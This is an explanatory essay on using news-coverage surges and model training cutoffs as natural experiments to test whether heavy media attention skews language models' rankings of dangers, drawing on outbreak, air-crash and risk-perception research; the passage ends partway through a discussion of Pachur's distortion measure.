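# News-coverage surges as natural experiments for salience effects in language models

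## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it news or discussion of news. Coverage of a single danger can rise far above its usual level for a few weeks (a coverage surge) while causes that kill many more people get few headlines. A model whose training text includes such a surge has learned from far more material about that danger than an earlier model had. Comparing the two could show whether heavy coverage makes a model rank a danger higher when a user asks which dangers matter most. Comparing later models could show whether the effect wears off.

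The outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius in spring 2026 illustrates how large the mismatch between attention and deaths can get. On 2 May the United Kingdom notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a cluster of severe respiratory illness on board. The cause was Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people; humans usually catch hantaviruses from infected rodents. By 2 July WHO (2026) had counted 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had travelled on the ship. Mishra (2026), in *Hantavirus-hit ship evacuation completed as quarantines begin*, wrote that the emergency had "gripped global health attention for weeks". Malaria killed an estimated 634,000 people in 2025, according to WHO figures reported by Reuters in *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says* (Santhosh, 2026). At that rate malaria kills three people about every two and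 a half minutes, yet it draws far less attention.

The order of events on the Hondius also matters. The Columbia Journalism Review's *'A Press Conference Would Be Nice'* (2026), an interview with Helen Branswell of Stat News, opens with the chronology. The first patient died on 11 April, his widow died before she could get home to the Netherlands, and a third passenger died on 2 May, the day WHO was notified. Weeks of extensive coverage followed, with no further deaths.

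Branswell called the coverage "overwhelming". The MIT Press Reader's *Pleasure, Plague, and Panic* found the commentary on cruise-ship epidemics "so disproportionate to their epidemiological significance" that it needed explaining. By contrast, Hsu (2026) complained in *The most concerning outbreak right now isn’t Ebola or hantavirus* that measles, the leading cause of vaccine-preventable child deaths worldwide, gets little notice.

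### How a model learns, and where its data stop

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every word or word fragment (token) that could come next. In the first phase of training, pretraining, the developer runs the function over the collected text, compares the probabilities with the tokens that in fact come next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the right token would have received a higher probability. Over a text of N tokens, training pushes down this quantity:

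loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before it)

Every token has the same weight in that sum, so a thousand-word article about the Hondius counts as much as a thousand-word article about malaria. The number of people who died affects the sum only to the extent that the articles mention it. The formula depends on exposure, meaning how much text about a danger the model trained on.

Exposure differs somewhat from coverage because developers select and clean their text. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and other material, some of it written by other models. It also reports filtering the data and removing duplicates. A wire story printed in two hundred newspapers could therefore count two hundred times or once, depending on how the developer removes duplicates.

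The training cutoff is the developer's stated date for the latest text in a model's training data. It usually falls some months before the model's public release. Anthropic's specifications page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives a release date of 9 June 2026 and a training-data cutoff of January 2026, so this model came out just after the hantavirus surge but was trained on text from before it. The page also lists a separate "reliable knowledge" cutoff, again January 2026. The two dates can differ because a model may have patchy knowledge of the last months of its data.

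Post-training follows pretraining and turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic describes the goal for Sonnet 5.5 as an effective assistant that follows a written set of values.

Post-training complicates any test of news effects. If graders reward answers that cite mortality statistics, a model may rank malaria far above hantavirus no matter how much more its pretraining text covered hantavirus. Two models with identical pretraining but different post-training could therefore differ in their stated rankings, meaning the order of importance they give when a user asks them to list dangers, compare them or allocate funding to address them.

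### Burden, salience and availability

Burden is the harm a danger does over a stated period and in a stated population, usually counted in deaths. A count of three deaths covers one ship in one spring, but Andes virus also infects people on land in Argentina and Chile, so a yearly worldwide figure for hantaviruses would be higher. The choice of population matters even more for malaria. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that 95% of malaria deaths were in the WHO African Region, most of them among children under five, so a model that ranks malaria low for someone in Utah is not making a mistake.

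Burden also differs from lethality. On the Hondius, three of 13 patients died, or 23%. Malaria killed roughly one in 450 of the 287 million people who caught it in 2025. The ship's outbreak was about a hundred times deadlier per case, but malaria killed about 200,000 times as many people.

Burden figures are estimates, and they get revised. In December 2025 WHO put malaria deaths in 2024 at 610,000. A year later it described the 2025 figure of 634,000 as a rise of about 6,000, which implies that it had revised 2024 upward to about 628,000. The revision alone is thousands of times the Hondius toll. Uncertainty of this size could change which of two dangers should rank higher if their tolls are close, but the gap between malaria and the Hondius toll is far too large for that. A ranking is easiest to judge against steady killers, which are causes such as malaria, heart disease or road crashes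 whose tolls are large and fairly constant from year to year.

Salience is how prominent a danger is in what people read and talk about. The salience effect is the part of a danger's rank that comes from how much people discuss it rather than from its burden. This definition is hard to apply because discussion can be evidence of how severe a danger is. Branswell pointed out that readers who see wall-to-wall coverage "reasonably assume" that the event is severe. They are often right. In January 2020, for example, nobody could be sure how far the new coronavirus would spread, and heavy coverage was the proper response. But the inference from coverage to severity fails in the case of the Hondius, where she thought the broad public health implications were "insignificant unless you were on that ship".

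In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In their best-known demonstration, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K as the third letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that first place is twice as common. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in a variant of the study.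 The errors came from using availability to judge frequency, since people could judge availability itself well. In another study, people had seven seconds to guess how many items they could name in a category, such as four-legged animals, and their guesses correlated at 0.93 with the numbers that people produced in two minutes.

News coverage could plausibly cause the same error. Tversky and Kahneman noted that repetition strengthens associations in memory, and that people using the availability heuristic reason in the opposite direction, judging how frequent an event is by how strong the association is. A surge in coverage can repeat mentions of an event without the event becoming more frequent, so it could lead people to overestimate how often the event happens.

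Language models also build associations out of repetition, but applying the idea to them needs evidence. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) argued that human biases probably pass into models both through human-written text and through the human instructions and ratings used in post-training. They tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. They gave each model two versions of a decision, which differed only in one detail that should not matter, and measured how much the answer changed. The results show that irrelevant details in a question can change a model's answer, but not where this weakness came from or whether a month of headlines in the training data has any effect on a ranking.

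### The cutoff as a natural experiment

A single measurement taken during a surge in news coverage is weak evidence of the coverage's effect. In mid-May 2026, KSL's *Poll* of 802 registered voters in Utah found that 56% were at least somewhat concerned about the hantavirus outbreak. Without a poll from April, we can't tell how much of that concern came from the news and how much people would have reported anyway when asked about a frightening disease. By June it was also too late to find a fair comparison group, because anyone who had missed the story entirely was probably unusual in other ways.

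Models offer something that people do not. As long as a developer keeps an older model in service, researchers can go on querying a version whose training text ends before the surge, and set its answers beside those of a version whose text includes it. (They have to switch off web search first, or the older model can simply look the outbreak up.)

That arrangement resembles what epidemiologists and economists call a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines one as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or groups with different degrees of exposure. The overview *Natural Experiments* traces the method in public health back to John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London. Snow compared households whose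 water company drew from a sewage-fouled stretch of the Thames with neighbours whose company had moved its intake upstream. The households had not sorted themselves by their risk of cholera, so the difference in deaths was evidence that the water was the cause.

Craig and colleagues give a modern example. In 2018 the Scottish government set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol, and researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland with those in England, which had no such policy. The English trends indicate what would probably have happened in Scotland without the minimum price.

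For language models, the "population" is a set of models, the exposure is the text of the surge, and the training cutoff date separates exposed models from unexposed ones. The developer chooses that date, not outside researchers, and presumably does so for reasons of schedule and cost unrelated to a news event such as a virus outbreak on a ship.

Whether this is enough depends on how strictly one defines a natural experiment. Some methodologists reserve the term for cases where exposure is "as-if randomised", meaning that units are exposed as if by chance. Craig and colleagues prefer a broader definition, partly because the narrow one is hard to pin down. Model cutoffs meet the broad definition but fall well short of the narrow one. A model with a later cutoff is nearly always a newer product as well, often with a different size and different post-training, and any of these differences could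 change how it ranks dangers. In a simple before-and-after comparison, their effects would be mistaken for effects of the news. Dangers that had no surge in coverage can serve as a comparison group, as England did in the Scottish study. If hantavirus ranks higher in the later model while equally obscure diseases stay where they were, coverage becomes a much better explanation than a general change in the model.

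### Two hypotheses, and the dates that limit them

The first hypothesis is that a surge in the training data raises a danger's stated rank above what its burden would justify. The second is that this rise shrinks in later versions. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model with a cutoff just before a surge ranks a disease ninth out of ten, and a model with a cutoff just after ranks it fifth. If the burden has not changed and the comparison diseases have not moved, that supports the first hypothesis. If a model from two years later ranks the disease eighth, that supports the second. If that model still ranks it fifth, the second hypothesis fails, but the first is unaffected.

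The two need separate tests because they depend on different processes. People's concern can fade as their memories do, but a new model typically trains on a collection that still contains the old articles, so their influence need not decline. It might decline if later text dilutes the articles or if retrospectives describe the scare as minor. Better post-training could produce the same drop for reasons unrelated to news.

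The wording of the question will also matter. "Which of these diseases kills more people?" has a factual answer that a capable model can probably give correctly regardless of the headlines. A request to divide a health budget leaves more room for judgment, so a salience effect seems more likely to appear there.

The main practical obstacle is that two of the most familiar surges, over Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016, happened before today's chat models existed. The transformer, the network design behind these models, dates from 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No chat model in general use has a training cutoff between 2014 and 2016, so to study those two surges, researchers need period-limited models, trained only on text from before a chosen date or from within a chosen period. General models are useful only for studying later surges.

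Anthropic's models are an example of what is available for studying the hantavirus surge. Their dates come from Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and the comparison table in its *Models overview*. The date for the newest model, Fable 5.2, comes from a later version of that table, and the date for Opus 5 comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

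| Claude models | Stated cutoff | Distance from the surge of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | August 2023 | almost three years before |
| Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | ten months before |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | nine months before |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | January 2026 | four months before |
| Opus 5 | May 2026 | same month |
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | one month after |

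This is a good spread for testing the first hypothesis. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are successive versions in one product line, with cutoffs on either side of the outbreak. They are about as close a pair as a commercial developer is likely to release without planning the comparison. However, Ebola was also in the news by early June, when Hsu was writing, so the later models' training data may include surges in coverage of two diseases.

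The second hypothesis is harder to test. Every current Claude model in the table has a cutoff in June 2026, when the story was a few weeks old and WHO was still following up contacts. Until developers release models with cutoffs well into 2027, a test of fading has to use an earlier surge, with at least one chat model whose cutoff falls before it and several whose cutoffs fall after it.

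## How far coverage outran deaths in five episodes

### The everyday mismatch

American news outlets write little about what kills most Americans, even when there is no surge in coverage. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths with news coverage in 2023 for the 12 leading causes of death in the United States, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. Together, these 15 causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. The study counted articles about each cause in the New York Times, in the Washington Post and on the Fox News website.

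An obituary that mentions cancer once is not really about cancer, so an article counted only if it mentioned the cause of death several times, as Acisu (2025) explains in a methods document with the same title. That rule often cut the number of articles by half or more. Acisu also searched more than 200 American national outlets and found similar shares, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and Covid and slightly less of terrorism.

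The table gives the results for the New York Times. The coverage shares for homicide and terrorism are approximate and follow from the multiples in the last column, which Our World in Data published.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Coverage relative to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | about a tenth |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | less than a sixth |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 times |
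| Homicide | under 1% | roughly 40% | 43 times |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | about 12% | over 18,000 times |

The Washington Post and Fox News made similar coverage choices despite their different politics. One reason, according to Our World in Data, is that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same each day.

The terrorism multiple is too high because it divides coverage of terrorism worldwide by deaths in the United States alone. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, but the article count includes terrorism in foreign conflicts, and that year Hamas attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people. The homicide multiple may have a milder form of the same problem, since its search terms include "killing" and "execution", which also appear in war reporting.

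A longer series shows the same pattern. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student, collected 823,406 articles that major American outlets published between 1999 and 2020, along with monthly death counts for 14 risks, according to a summary by his research group, the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab). In *Death in the news*, Isch reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. A death from terrorism therefore drew about 11,600 times as many articles as a death from heart disease (36 × 323).

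The same calculation on Our World in Data's figures for 2023 gives a ratio of about 190,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the periods covered. Isch's 22 years include September 2001, when terrorists killed almost 3,000 people in a day, while terrorism killed few people in the United States in 2023. A danger that kills rarely but in large numbers looks trivial in most single years, so its burden is only meaningful when measured over a long period.

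Isch also checked whether outlets write more about a risk in months when it kills more people. Coverage and deaths moved together for Alzheimer's disease but not for cancer. Across all 14 risks, changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. This weak link is bad for readers but useful for a natural experiment. If coverage rose only when deaths rose, a danger with more articles in the training data would usually also be killing more people, and researchers couldn't tell whether a model ranked it higher because of the coverage or because of the deaths.

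The experiment requires a change in coverage over time, though. Every model has learned from text that covers homicide heavily and heart disease very little, so comparing an older model with a newer one would show no difference due to this everyday mismatch.

A surge can also change the kind of text a model is trained on. Isch scored the tone of articles and found more negative and threatening language about sensational risks than about chronic diseases. In a sample of 1,540 articles, those on sensational risks often discussed policy, while those on chronic illness tended to give individuals advice. A model that ranks terrorism high among things governments should fund could have learned to do so from the framing as much as from the volume of coverage.

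### Ebola in 2014

Health authorities announced the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014. It caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths, according to the online magazine Think Global Health (2026). American television began covering it heavily only in the autumn, after Thomas Eric Duncan became the first person diagnosed with Ebola in the United States. He died in Dallas on 8 October.

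The best count of the surge comes from *Ebola Coverage On TV News Plummeted After Midterms*, a report by Savillo and Gertz for the liberal watchdog Media Matters. They searched transcripts of evening news programmes on six networks for segments whose topic was Ebola or in which at least two speakers discussed it. They left out passing mentions, teasers and repeats. They found 975 segments broadcast between 7 October and 3 November, of which CNN broadcast 335, an average of about 12 an evening.

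In the two weeks after the midterm elections on 4 November, the six networks broadcast 49 segments, ten of them on CNN. The weekly rate had fallen by 90%, from about 244 to about 25.

Savillo and Gertz connect the surge to the campaign. Republicans had made public safety, including Ebola, a central theme of their attacks on the Democrats, and the theme was no longer useful after the vote. But the last Ebola patients in the country were also recovering. Dallas got the all-clear in the same period, and Craig Spencer, a New York doctor and by then the only remaining patient, went home from hospital on 11 November. The election and the recoveries were so close together that totals for a few weeks can't separate their effects. A second death might have helped separate them, but Martin Salia, a doctor who had caught the virus in Sierra Leone, died in Nebraska on 17 November, the last day of the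 count.

RealClearPublicAffairs' *At Its Media Peak Ebola Got More Television News Coverage Than Covid-19* (2020) used an archive of broadcasts by CNN, MSNBC and Fox News. Ebola got more mentions on those channels in the week of 12 October 2014 than Covid-19 had got in any week up to late June 2020. Vocabulary may explain part of this surprising result, because presenters had one name for Ebola but called Covid "the coronavirus" or just "the virus" as often as not. Even so, Ebola got somewhere near as much coverage as a pandemic, with only a handful of American patients.

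The number of segments per death depends on which deaths are counted. The six weeks that Savillo and Gertz studied had 1,024 segments and two Ebola deaths in the United States, or 512 segments per death. The same segments come to one for every 11 deaths if all 11,325 deaths in the West African epidemic are counted.

At Isch's rate of one article per 323 deaths from heart disease, 1,024 items would correspond to about 330,000 deaths. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because television segments and newspaper articles are different units and Isch's rate is an average over 22 years. A proper comparison would take both counts from the same archive and year, using the same counting rule. The 2023 figures for terrorism and heart disease come closest, though the terrorism figure needs to be discounted.

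Ebola got far more attention per death than heart disease, whether or not we count the deaths in West Africa. We should count them when the question is about the world, and doing so makes the excess several thousand times smaller.

### Zika in 2016

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that gives most people mild symptoms or none, but infection during pregnancy can cause severe and sometimes fatal brain defects in the baby. After doctors in Brazil linked the virus to a cluster of babies with abnormally small heads (microcephaly), WHO declared an international emergency that lasted from 1 February to 18 November 2016.

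In *Perceived Risk of Mosquito-Borne Arboviruses in the Continental United States*, Lozano, Day and colleagues (2021) searched a database of American newspapers and found 33 articles that mentioned Zika in 2015 and 10,491 in 2016, more than 300 times as many. Coverage in American newspapers grew almost 90-fold between the beginning of January and the middle of February 2016, according to *Self-regulation of emotional responses to Zika*.

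For comparison, Lozano and colleagues ran the same search for West Nile virus, which mosquitoes also carry. It reached New York in 1999 and has since become established across most of the continental United States. Over about two decades it drew 37,239 articles, or roughly 1,700 to 1,800 a year. Zika drew 1,881 in August 2016 alone. West Nile had never drawn that many in a month, even in 2002, when it spread to 40 states.

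Zika meanwhile infected few people in the continental United States. Lozano and colleagues list 231 infections from local mosquitoes, all in Florida and Texas, and 47 through sex. That makes about 38 newspaper articles from 2016 for every infection that someone caught there. (Travellers brought in many more cases from abroad.)

Deaths are the wrong measure of burden for Zika. The main harm was lifelong disability in children, which a death count mostly misses, and most of it happened outside the United States. A researcher who used deaths alone would rank Zika near the bottom of any list and then mistake a model's reasonable concern about pregnant women for a salience effect. Years of healthy life lost would be a fairer measure because it counts both disability and death.

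Television and web news coverage of Zika in the United States did not follow the number of cases. In *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States*, Tizzoni, Panisson and colleagues (2020) compared daily counts of these stories with weekly case numbers. Coverage peaked in early February, with the WHO alert, and again in August, with the Olympic Games in Rio de Janeiro. Cases climbed slowly from January and peaked around the end of August. The correlation between coverage and new cases was 0.04 for television and 0.10 for web news, neither reliably different from zero. Newspaper coverage followed cases more closely, since the August peak that Lozano and colleagues counted fell near the peak in cases. Public interest, which Tizzoni and colleagues measured by visits to Wikipedia's pages on Zika, was highest in February, when the country had only a few imported cases,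 and did not return to that level in the summer, when there were many more.

*The Effects of Zika Virus Risk Coverage on Familiarity, Knowledge and Behavior*, which analyzed 2,782 American news items from February to September 2016, also found a spike in coverage around the Olympics. Journalists wrote more about mosquitoes and microcephaly, which are easy to picture, than about sexual transmission.

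The size of this surge depends on the medium. The GDELT Project's *How Does Coronavirus Coverage Volume Stack Up Against Ebola And Zika?* charts airtime on the three American cable news channels, where Zika appears as "two tiny bumps" beside Ebola. Zika coverage in 2016 hardly surged by that measure, but its rise in newspapers was one of the steepest on record for a mosquito-borne disease. Language models learn from text, so the newspaper count is the better guide to their training data, though broadcast transcripts also appear online.

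After 2016 the number of articles mentioning Zika fell, with smaller peaks each August. The number rose again in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, although Zika had not come back. Most of that year's articles cited Zika as an example of a recent pandemic. A surge in coverage can lead to later mentions, and models with later training cutoffs learn from those too.

Reprints inflate all these numbers. Lozano and colleagues removed duplicates from their data but still found that the headline "Obama Raps Congress Over Zika Funding" had appeared 34 times.

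### Flight MH370 and the attention that crashes get

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board and vanished from radar. American cable news, especially CNN, followed the search for weeks, although there was usually little to report beyond new search areas and theories. At its 2025 rate, malaria kills 239 people in about three hours and twenty minutes.

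Wikipedia records how often people open each article, so its page views can be used to compare attention to different plane crashes. *Dynamics and biases of online attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) examined how editing and reading in the English and Spanish editions varied with the number of deaths, the airline's home region, and the place and date of the crash.

Deaths explained only part of the attention that crashes received. Editors of the English edition were quicker to cover crashes of North American airlines, while the airline's region affected readers' attention only when many people had died. Any test that uses crashes should therefore compare crashes of airlines from the same region, since English text makes up a large part of what most chat models learn from.

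The decline in attention was much more regular. Attention fell away within about a week, at the same pace whether a crash killed few people or many, although deadlier crashes started from a higher peak. MH370 may be an exception, because a missing aircraft keeps producing news, unlike a crash with a known site.

Attention to an old event can return when a similar one occurs. *The memory remains* (2017), a later paper by García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues, found this in Wikipedia articles about crashes. Readers who come for a new crash move on to earlier ones, especially those that resemble it or that its article links to. On average, the old crashes together gained more attention this way than the new crash received. Zika's return to the newspapers in 2020 looks like the same effect.

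Page views measure what people read, not how much text exists. A model is trained on the article rather than its page views, and the article stays online and may keep growing after most of its readers have left.

### Two outbreaks in May 2026

The hantavirus outbreak on the MV Hondius became public on 3 May 2026. Dawn's *Hantavirus outbreak tests post-Covid health communications playbook* (2026), a Reuters report from 15 May, describes how health officials tried to keep up with public alarm. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, wrote an open letter to the people of Tenerife, where the ship had docked, telling them "this is not another Covid". Health officials in Illinois felt they had to calm people about a hantavirus case unconnected to the ship. "We have kind of lost perspective," said Gustavo Palacios, a hantavirus expert at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York.

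The cruise-ship setting probably explains much of the coverage. Early in the Covid pandemic, the Diamond Princess was quarantined off Japan while nearly a quarter of the 3,000 or so people on board caught the virus and 14 died. Krutika Kuppalli of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Centre told Reuters that the memory was causing an emotional reaction. A cluster of the same size in a mountain village would hardly have caused the same reaction.

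By 14 May health authorities had reported 11 of the eventual 13 cases and all three deaths. Health workers traced contacts in 33 countries and territories. On 2 July WHO concluded that the outbreak no longer posed a public health risk.

There appears to be no credible published count of news articles about the Hondius, so there are no reliable figures yet for how high this surge peaked or how quickly it declined. Anyone who wants to use it to test language models will have to count the articles first. They could use Our World in Data's method, because it draws on Media Cloud, an archive open to anyone.

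The second outbreak that month turned out very differently. On 15 May health authorities confirmed Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species that the country's most widely available tests do not reliably detect. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 65 suspected deaths. According to Think Global Health, that was five times the size of the West African outbreak when it became public in 2014. The earliest known suspected case was a nurse who fell ill on 24 April, but the virus had probably been spreading before then.

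The toll then climbed for months. Congo's health ministry had confirmed 48 deaths by 1 June. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a series of bulletins on the outbreak, put the figure at 3,267 by 7 September. Scripps News' *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) appeared on 30 November, and two days later WHO reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths. Between the September and December bulletins, Ebola killed about 34 people a day, which is roughly the entire Hondius toll every two hours.

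Even these figures may be too low. In July, when Congo was reporting nearly 2,000 cases, WHO officials thought the true number might be four times as high, according to KFF Health News' *Ebola Cases In Congo Are Grossly Undercounted, WHO Says* (2026).

Again, there appears to be no published count of news coverage. The closest substitute is WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026), which tracks public conversations about health in Africa. It records a clear peak on 15 May, the day of the announcement, but the report ends that day. Nearly all the deaths came later, and finding out whether coverage rose with them would require counting the articles.

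The newest Claude models have stated cutoffs in June 2026, so anything they learned about the outbreak dates from when confirmed deaths still numbered in the dozens or low hundreds. If a model ranked the outbreak high on that basis, the ranking would have seemed exaggerated in June but well founded by December.

### Deaths counted afterwards and deaths feared at the time

All these comparisons use final death tolls, which nobody knew during the coverage. Editors deciding what to run about Ebola in October 2014 were working from a terrifying forecast.

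*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 23 September, projected how the disease would spread in Liberia and Sierra Leone if nothing more were done and people did not change their behaviour. Under those conditions, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. Because many patients never reached a clinic or a register, the CDC team multiplied that figure by 2.5 to account for missing cases, which gave 1.4 million.

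The whole epidemic ended with 28,600 reported cases. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000 reported cases, though people often use the 1.4 million figure. Even the 550,000 was about 19 times the final count.

The projection was meant more as an argument for building treatment units quickly than as a forecast. The same paper included a scenario in which, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited the spread. In that scenario, the epidemic would be almost over by the same January date.

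Judged by what people could reasonably fear in September 2014, heavy coverage looks much less disproportionate. The natural yardstick here is expected deaths, which weigh each possible outcome by its probability:

expected deaths = Σ (probability of an outcome × deaths in that outcome)

Suppose a hypothetical outbreak has a 98% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 2% chance of killing 500,000. Its expected toll is 9,800 plus 10,000, or 19,800. The 2% chance accounts for about half of that, but 49 times out of 50 the final count will be 10,000 and won't reflect the larger risk. Steady causes of death such as heart disease have no comparable chance of a far higher toll, so their expected and counted deaths are nearly the same.

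Defenders of the coverage can also argue that it helped contain the outbreak by bringing in money, staff and beds, which prevented deaths. If so, dividing coverage by deaths is misleading, because coverage that prevented more deaths will look more excessive.

It is hard to establish how much of this is true of American television in 2014, since there was no second epidemic without the publicity to compare it with. The evidence from timing is mixed. President Obama announced on 16 September that he was sending troops to help in Liberia, weeks before coverage peaked in October, so the peak cannot have caused that decision. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency Ebola funding in December, after the peak, and the alarm that autumn may well have helped.

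Still, the argument justifies reports on Liberia and Sierra Leone, where more attention could save lives, but does little to justify the hours that American channels spent on a Dallas health worker quarantined on a cruise ship, or on whether terrorists might use Ebola as a weapon. Savillo and Gertz quote the USA Today columnist Rem Rieder, who wrote that four American cases were "hardly an epidemic". And if concern for West Africa had been driving the coverage, the coverage should not have dropped by 90% in November, when the epidemic there was far from over.

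This makes Ebola in 2014 an awkward test case for language models. If a model trained on text from that autumn put Ebola near the top of its list, the ranking could equally reflect the panic or the CDC's forecast, which was the best official estimate available.

Ebola in 2026 is an even worse example of coverage without burden, because its burden did rise. A later model should rank the disease higher than an earlier one did, and a researcher who counted the whole rise as a salience effect would be penalizing the model for learning about a real change. But the 6,209 confirmed deaths equal only about three and a half days of malaria deaths. Ebola may deserve a place near the top of a list for Ituri and North Kivu, the provinces with most of the new cases, but it doesn't belong above malaria on a worldwide list judged by deaths so far.

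The Hondius outbreak scores well on both measures, since few people died and health authorities expected few deaths from the beginning. Andes virus had circulated in Argentina and Chile for decades without causing a large outbreak among humans, and samples from the ship showed no meaningful change in the virus. The response may have helped keep the outbreak small. 317 high-risk contacts went through quarantine, and WHO credits early isolation of a patient on the island of Tristan da Cunha with preventing further spread there. But the tracing began with an official notification between governments, so it would presumably have gone ahead with a tenth of the news coverage.

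An air crash is a cleaner test than an epidemic because the number of dead is known almost at once and coverage can't change it. The exception is a crash that reveals a fault in other aircraft. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board, and less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia with 157. The same flight-control software contributed to both crashes, so after the first one the expected toll was higher than 189 and close attention to the cause was useful. Some of the attention to MH370 was useful too, because the cause was unknown while the coverage lasted. The best crash for a test is therefore one that investigators quickly traced to something particular to that flight.

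## Whether people's own risk judgments follow the news

The expectation that language models will absorb a bias from the news rests largely on the belief that people who read a lot about murders and tornadoes overestimate how many people die from them. Most of the support for that belief comes from one 1970s study, and most later data don't show the same pattern. There is better evidence that news coverage affects what people call urgent and which disasters governments respond to.

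### The 41 causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) chose 41 causes of death, ranging from botulism, which killed about two Americans a year, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000. They gave 106 pairs of these causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

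People usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but they made some large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose stroke. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most of the students chose tornadoes.

In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The group given the road accident figure put heart disease at about 26,000 deaths, less than 4% of the true number.

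The researchers fitted a curve to this general tendency and compared each cause with it. Accidents, pregnancy, floods, tornadoes and cancer were above the curve in both groups, while diabetes, heart disease, tuberculosis, asthma and lightning were below it. "Overestimated" in this study therefore means above the curve, even if the estimate is below the true number. The students who had the road accident figure put homicide at about 8,400 deaths, less than half the true number but twice what the curve predicted for a cause of its size.

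The researchers went through the local newspaper, the Eugene Register-Guard, for every day of alternate months in 1975, counting the deaths it reported from each cause and measuring the column space in square inches. In those 184 days, the paper reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide killed more people, and it gave homicide 14 times as much space as suicide.

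Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a companion analysis of newspapers in 1979. In a passage quoted in the web essay *Charting Death*, they report about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together. In the same passage, they write that disease kills almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but the death rates in the 1978 study give a ratio of about 92.

The number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated with the students' errors (their distances from the curve) at 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other, higher than any other measure the researchers tried. This is the main evidence that people's mistakes follow the news. But Lichtenstein and colleagues also pointed out that students know few people who have died of stroke or diabetes and may know several who have died on the road. That difference would produce some of the same errors even without newspaper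 coverage.

### A second look at the evidence

The claim became a textbook example of the availability heuristic. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, quotes Kahneman's conclusion that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". But the original researchers identified the pattern from the causes that lay furthest from the curve, and never tested whether dramatic causes as a group differed from undramatic ones.

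Pachur checked the 816 articles from his literature search for studies that used at least 20 of the 41 causes and measured both people's estimates and media coverage. Only two qualified, one from Germany in 2005 and one from Switzerland in 2012, and he had worked on both. He used descriptions in the original papers to class 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and left out two that he couldn't classify this way. He also had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was, and their ratings largely agreed with his classification.

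His measure of bias uses ranks. Within a list of N causes, the rarest has rank 1 and the most frequent has rank N. Pachur converts each rank r to a number between 0 and 1:

relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

distortion = judged relative rank − actual relative rank

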